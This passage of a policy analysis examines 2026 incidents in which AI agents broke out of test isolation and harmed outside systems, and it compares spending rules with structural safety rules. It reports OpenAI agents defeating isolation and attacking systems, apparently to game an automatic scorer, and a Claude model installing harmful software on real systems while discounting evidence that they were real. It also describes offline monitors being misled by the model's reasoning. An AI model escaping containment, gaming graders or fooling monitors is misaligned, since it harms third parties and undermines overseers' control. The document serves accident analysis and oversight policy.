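STPA's questions help locate the failure. The safety constraint was that agents under test must not reach outside systems. On 27 June the people who could have enforced it did not give the command to stop, and on 7 July the tests restarted too soon. Both decisions depended on the responders' process model, their picture of what was going on. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the message board or its importance, although an internal team had seen agents use such a board six weeks before.

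OpenAI's report does not identify one person or team that was responsible for this kind of event. It says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides to pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. This suggests that these responsibilities were not already clear.

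The events also moved slowly. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the attack, whereas at Three Mile Island about two hours passed before somebody spotted the stuck valve. Leveson and colleagues say that local authority requires a safe state to move to, and the on-call staff had one because a software test can be stopped safely at any moment. So although OpenAI's test environment was complex in Perrow's sense, it was not tightly coupled, at least for the first two weeks, and the accident would not have been inevitable under his theory.

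The repair of 5 and 6 July shows the limits of fixing individual parts of a system. The responders closed the routes they knew about, but within about two days agents had reached the internet by another route. After the repair, the unsolved tasks were still in the test and the shared service was still in place.

OpenAI's own table of events makes it hard to fully accept its description of the incident as "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. Agents reached the internet in May, took control of the shared service in June and broke out again in July. On 19 July they regained control with a different model from the one that drove the attack.

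OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and expanded automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. Earlier monitoring had focused more on staff who used agents for coding than on research. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's response to the incident and its planned remedies were also outside their remit. Their investigation therefore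 can't confirm why the test continued after 27 June, and that reason matters most for judging the organization.

The two reports also differ over why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In both accounts, unsolvable tasks made cheating more attractive, so removing such tasks is a sensible remedy either way.

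### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth, from January 2026. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, 15 real systems installed harmful software that the model had published.

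Two organizations shared responsibility. The partner's environment contained the error, but Anthropic chose to run its models there without their usual safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Unlike in the cases of the sprinklers and the flood-prevention program, a component did fail here, since the environment was supposed to be sealed. The organizational question is why that one error was enough to cause the incident.

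The system lacked feedback on whether the seal held. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene, but nobody did. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

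Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, though Claude was reviewing models from its own family.

This partly resembles the loss of Mars Polar Lander. The models started with false information, "no internet", much as the lander's software held a false touchdown signal, and later evidence did not correct it. In July Anthropic accordingly described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

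Anthropic has since revised its explanation and now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. When its researchers reran the most serious case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A corrected instruction might therefore not have been enough, and an analysis of the control structure alone would miss part of the cause.

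Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and made several changes before resuming them. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must now verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the tasks are solvable, state what is out of bounds, and monitor the runs as they happen.

Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, could make the same mistake as the model, a weakness Sagan would recognize. When Anthropic tested them on the transcripts of the incidents, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. Challenger's two O-rings similarly failed in the same cold. The live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

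### Could more money have prevented these incidents?

Anthropic's April effort is the closest thing to a test of whether spending more improves safety. The company spent months on security and gave up product work, but it writes that the effort overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The January incident came before the effort, but the others came during or after it. Spending more on the same priorities would not have fixed the gap in evaluations.

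It costs little to check whether a test environment can reach the internet, or to require that serious alerts stop a test until somebody has explained them. At OpenAI, monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both times, so the lack of a clear rule for stopping did more harm than a lack of tools.

Money could still have helped. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company is assessing itself in hindsight, but extending monitoring to research does need computing power and staff. A made-up example shows how better monitoring and better responses to alerts combine. Suppose monitors catch 60% of dangerous runs and staff stop half of those, so the company stops 30% of dangerous runs. Buying monitors that catch 90% raises this to 45%. Keeping the old monitors but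 adopting a rule under which staff stop 90% of the runs they are alerted to raises it to 54%. Doing both raises it to 81%.

This is the multiplier version of the risk function, where q is people's willingness to stop. The OpenAI case suggests that q was low in June, but one case isn't enough to estimate its value.

Anthropic's spending on training created a need for more oversight. Its models learn partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt tasks and receive rewards for success. By spring 2026 the company was producing task environments faster than it could vet them. Some rewarded cheating, and others could not be solved honestly. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The simulated guard force in Ghaffarzadegan's model declined for a similar reason, because recruitment outgrew the capacity to supervise. More reviewers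 would have helped, but reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

The remedies also took substantial resources, mainly time. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack and of models derived from it. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Good organization therefore required safety effort too. Much of this effort came after the accidents, as the extra maintenance at Texas City did, so simply comparing companies' effort with their incidents in 2026 would be misleading.

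### The case for funding alignment research

*Alignment* means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. A well-aligned model would have stopped when it found itself on the open internet, whatever the state of the test environment. On this view the incidents expose an unsolved research problem, and funding can speed up research.

Anthropic has some evidence that researchers can find and treat the causes of the problem. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, more than it had before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models did. A safety budget can pay for cleaning up training environments.

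Newer models also did better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and its audits before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious.

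AI may make this research cheaper. Anthropic has tried using Claude to develop methods for reducing alignment failures and reports encouraging results. If that works at scale, developers could turn compute into alignment research fairly directly, as Jensen and colleagues assume. But the failures in the experiment were narrower than those in real products, the tests were only proxies for real behaviour, and the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

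The 30% figure comes from a scenario built to provoke the behaviour. The rate in ordinary tests is certainly much lower, but developers run those tests many thousands of times. If a model goes out of bounds once in 10,000 runs, there is an 86% chance that it will do so at least once in 20,000 runs. Reducing the rate to one in 100,000 lowers that chance to 18%.

A sealed environment lowers the risk further. If the seal fails independently of the model's behaviour, the probability of dangerous behaviour can be multiplied by the probability that the seal fails. The failure at Anthropic was roughly independent, since somebody else had left the connection open. At OpenAI, the agents defeated the isolation, so the same abilities that made them dangerous also weakened the safeguard. A risk function that multiplies the two probabilities would underestimate the risk there, and more so as models become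 more capable.

The instructions and software around a model can affect safety more than the model itself. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that it uses in its products, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100. The result is preliminary, and the company designed the test after the incident. But the improvement is far larger than the one between Mythos 5 and its successors, and OpenAI achieved it without retraining a model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test of a model alone can establish whether it is safe. The choice of model still matters, though, because Anthropic's models behaved differently in identical simulations.

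A spending-based model is probably most accurate for alignment research, provided the money goes toward known causes of misalignment. Even then, someone in the organization has to decide whether to act on the results, for example by removing a flawed training environment or delaying a release.

### What outsiders can find out

Outside reviews from late 2026 depended heavily on their terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

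In November METR published two reviews based on much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes METR's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern in a race, but the redactions leave a modeller relying on METR's judgement.

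Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

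A modeller, regulator or investor can ask for much of the relevant evidence before an accident. They should put the same questions to developers with no reported incidents, because Anthropic had none to report until it searched. The most useful items are:

- **Spending with its definitions.** The developer should state what it counts as safety work, the total that any percentage refers to, and how long it has paused training, tests or releases for safety reasons.
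- **Authority to stop.** For each kind of high-risk test, the developer should name who can halt it, who approves the restart, and whether either person also has to meet the project's deadline.
- **A full log of alerts.** This should cover at least a year and include the alerts that staff closed as harmless, with the time from each alert to a decision and the number of dismissals that later proved wrong.
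- **A list of what each safeguard covers.** It should name the exceptions, such as contractors, outside partners and internal research.
- **Records of isolation checks.** Partners' test environments should be included, along with the date of each check and what it found.
- **Tasks that no model has solved.** The developer should say how many its tests and training contain, and who decides whether to remove them.
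- **Trials of the monitors.** These should include cases in which a model's reasoning is wrong but persuasive.
- **Terms of outside reviews.** Reviewers should disclose which dates and decisions they could examine, whether they could interview staff, who paid them, and what the developer could redact or veto.
- **Follow-up on remedies.** Six months and a year after an incident, somebody outside the project should check whether staff still apply the new rules, especially when a release is late.

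## Deciding whether a rule should require spending or structure

A regulator with this evidence still has to decide what to require. If safety were simply bought, the natural rule would be a minimum safety budget, or a subsidy of the kind that Jensen and colleagues found can help or harm a race. If safety depends on the control structure, the rule should specify who can stop a dangerous activity, what evidence they need, and who checks them.

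### Promises to spend

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, so that this funding would be comparable with funding for capabilities. A third of the estimated $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion. The call is still only a proposal, and none of the three instruments compared below sets a share.

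OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen sources familiar with the team, reported that the team's total computing power had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

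According to Quartz, one source said OpenAI never made clear whether its 20% pledge meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The choice of base matters even more. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes a 20% pledge, and then uses 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years. The pledge could mean 20 units, if it covers a fifth of the original 100, or 300 units, if it covers a fifth of each year's compute. The 20 units would be 1.3% of everything the company uses in that time.

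OpenAI was still publishing the 20% claim after it disbanded the Superalignment team. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), an entry in a service that tracks company policies, found the claim in an OpenAI document last updated in May 2026, with no description of how it is measured. The blog post *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) says that in February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which the post calls Superalignment's successor, after sixteen months.

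This history counts more against voluntary pledges than against spending rules. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, and if Fortune's sources are right, the leaders who broke it also decided on each request for chips. A law with a clear definition might have got the team the chips it was promised.

### What spending rules do well

An inspector can compare a spending figure with a legal minimum in an afternoon, if the law defines what counts. Judging an organization takes much longer. METR's investigation of four incidents at Anthropic will run for at least eight weeks. Inspectors should also agree more often on the total of a set of invoices than on the quality of a safety culture.

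A minimum share adjusts to a company's size and protects its safety team from having to argue for every chip. If every competitor has to meet it, a careful company falls less far behind its rivals.

Recent modelling suggests that the timing and source of safety spending matter as well as the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a single planner who divides an AI laboratory's compute between research, safety and serving customers during a dangerous period of rapid progress. One rule takes the safety compute from customers and uses most of it early. When customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received in that period, this rule came within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule tested, which could also cut research. A law requiring the same share every year would miss the benefit of acting early.

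The model assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, so it can't show what happens when a company uses that compute badly. It also includes no rival companies, so it leaves out the extra racing that a minimum safety share caused in Gan's model.

### A structural rule that has worked: SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan explained the likely causes to Congress forty years later in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). He said the Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, which was as many as they could test without delaying the vessel. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that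 more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

The Navy thinks at least one joint burst and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then probably blocked the pipes used to blow water out of the ballast tanks. More inspections could have found more bad joints, but the Navy already had a sample in which one joint in seven was bad, and the submarine still went to sea.

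The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. The programme is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and let it return to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. When the Navy adopted fly-by-wire steering, it wrote separate certification requirements modelled on SUBSAFE. It dates those requirements to 2004.

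Three offices share the work at headquarters, and none reports to another. Program managers handle cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions. A safety and quality office runs the programme and audits everyone who works on it. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, the program manager must present the case for it with the other two offices in the room, and any of the three can stop the process until its concern is resolved. In June 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had no clear rule about who should stop a test after a serious alert.

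The case rests on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning signed records of each weld, test and material. The Navy won't certify work that is missing a record, however well it was done. Auditors check these records and a sample of the installed equipment for each submarine. In separate audits, they examine the organizations involved, including shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters, and watch work in progress.

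Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the forty years after that it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan testified that the programme wouldn't have prevented its loss. The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect if submarines were already becoming safer before 1963, as better designs and training would suggest. But even if the loss rate had already halved, the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines on average in those forty years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1%.

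The record doesn't show which part of the programme deserves the credit. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office only in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began, during a review of whether discipline had slipped. The office's audits found discrepancies, and after the Challenger disaster senior reviewers reported complacency "fostered by past success" and standards that people had begun to treat as goals. The written rules hadn't stopped the drift that Rasmussen described, although the Navy caught it before another submarine sank.

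NASA sent a team to study the Navy's SUBSAFE program about six months before the Columbia accident. The team singled out the program's clear requirements, rare waivers, and checks by people outside its management (NASA, 2002). The team also noted that the Navy had stayed safe while its resources were constrained, which supports the view that structure can improve safety in ways that money doesn't.

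Meeting a structural requirement still costs money. Sullivan gave Congress no figure for the programme. He did say that the Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 to maintain its expertise, for a net gain of only 300, and that he was worried about further cuts. In a set of slides, Rear Admiral Duryea lists the unacceptable consequences of failure and the great pressures of cost and schedule as reasons the submarine force invests "so much" in checking compliance.

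AI companies differ from the submarine force in ways that matter for copying SUBSAFE. The Navy writes the requirements, pays for the submarine and can refuse to let it sail. NASA also notes in its comparison that submarines rely heavily on earlier designs. An AI company may replace its main model several times a year. Engineers know what flooding is and can measure how well a joint resists it, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model will misbehave.

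The narrow scope may transfer best to AI. The requirement "no agent under test reaches an outside system" is about as specific as "no water enters the hull", and a company could require signed evidence that it is met before each test without first solving alignment.

### The rules as they stood in December 2026

The *EU Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. The European Commission states that the code's safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign agree to divide responsibility for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the people in charge should have appropriate resources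 and that staff should be able to challenge decisions. Signatories also accept that dealing with systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources" (European Commission, 2025), but they don't commit to an amount. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to request information, examine models and order recalls on 2 August 2026.

Illinois requires more checking. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first in any American state to make them hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise and assess both the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no financial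 interest in the developer beyond the fee, which can't depend on the result. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the law as a move from making companies describe their safety processes to making them show that the processes work.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates for putting the accord into effect on 3 December.

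The table labels each main duty "money" if a company could meet it just by paying for something, "structure" if it settles who decides, reports or checks, and "both" if it settles one of these and also requires staff, purchases or lost time.

| Instrument | Duty | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance roles | Structure | Applies to companies that signed |
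| EU Code | Give the people in charge appropriate resources | Money, with no amount | Applies to companies that signed |
| EU Code | Let staff challenge decisions, and remind them how the law protects whistleblowers | Structure | Applies to companies that signed |
| EU Code | Hold back a model until its systemic risks are acceptable | Both | Applies to companies that signed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Structure | Starts 1 January 2027 |
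| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year | Both | Starts 1 January 2028 at the earliest |
| White House accord | Run controls that monitor models during training and use | Both | Minimum standards due 31 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Form a team to check the controls | Both | Due 31 December 2026 |
| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor | Both | Due 31 December 2026 |
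| White House accord | Have a board committee review compliance | Structure | Companies aim to hold the first meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Only one of the ten duties is mainly about money, and a company could claim to meet it at almost any level of spending. Governments have so far chosen to require structure, but most of it is not yet in place, so nobody can tell whether it works.

### How spending rules go wrong

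Companies can meet a spending rule by relabelling existing work as safety. Suppose a developer spends 100 units on research, of which 5 go to safety, and a new law requires 20. It already spends 15 units on keeping its service running, testing its products and protecting its data. If the law defines safety broadly enough to include this work, the developer complies without changing what it does.

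A narrow definition of safety spending creates a different problem, because lawmakers then decide what companies should buy. A rule that counted only alignment research would have given OpenAI no credit for better isolation of its tests, which might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. One that counted only compute would favour compute-heavy work over a reviewer with the authority to say no.

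### How structural rules go wrong

Structural rules depend on evidence, and people can fake it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, for 30 years a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made Navy submarine hull castings that had failed laboratory tests. Its director of metallurgy hid the failures by falsifying the results for more than 200 productions of steel, and later pleaded guilty to fraud. Fox News reports that the Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the danger to its submarines. An auditor who read the foundry's forms would have seen passing results, but retesting a few castings could have revealed the fraud.

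An AI audit could fail in the same way without any fraud. The Illinois auditor checks a developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so a vague framework is easier to pass than a strict one. The developer also picks and pays the auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, the auditors work for the Navy, and the shipyard doesn't write the requirements.

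Outsiders will see only part of the result, because companies publish a summary and a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. Carahsoft, a technology supplier that summarizes the law for public agencies, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every half hour.

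The accord gives its auditors even less guidance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the six companies could each pass a different audit. The companies plan to agree on standards among themselves. If they do, their results will at least be comparable, but they will have written the standards they have to meet.

Structural rules are also harder on small companies. Suppose a checking team, an annual audit and an incident desk cost $4 million a year whatever a developer's size. That is 0.2% of a $2 billion research budget and 20% of a $20 million one. A 10% spending floor would take the same share from both. Lawmakers have dealt with this mainly by exempting small developers. The Illinois audits cover only large developers, and the chairs who drafted the EU chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to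 their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. The exemption is reasonable as long as small companies can't build the most dangerous systems. If that changed, regulators would have to revisit it.

### Choosing between them

The log of alerts described in the previous section can help a regulator choose between requiring spending and requiring structure. Suppose a developer's monitors raised 100 serious alerts last year and staff failed to deal properly with 40. If most of the 40 waited for weeks because nobody was free to look at them, the developer needs more people, and a spending floor would probably help. If staff looked at most of them promptly but let the work continue because a release was due, the developer needs a rule about who can stop the work, because extra money would pay for more alerts that nobody acts on.

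Many companies will have problems with both spending and structure, and a regulator can address both in one rule. The rule could require each developer to set aside a stated share of its compute, measured against the current year's total, and put it under a safety lead whom product managers can't overrule. The developer would publish the share using a fixed definition, so the figure is quick to check, and an auditor would ask the safety lead whether anybody had refused a request. Under such a rule, OpenAI's leaders could not have turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips within the 20% of compute they had promised it, and the dispute over what the percentage meant would have had to happen before they made the promise.
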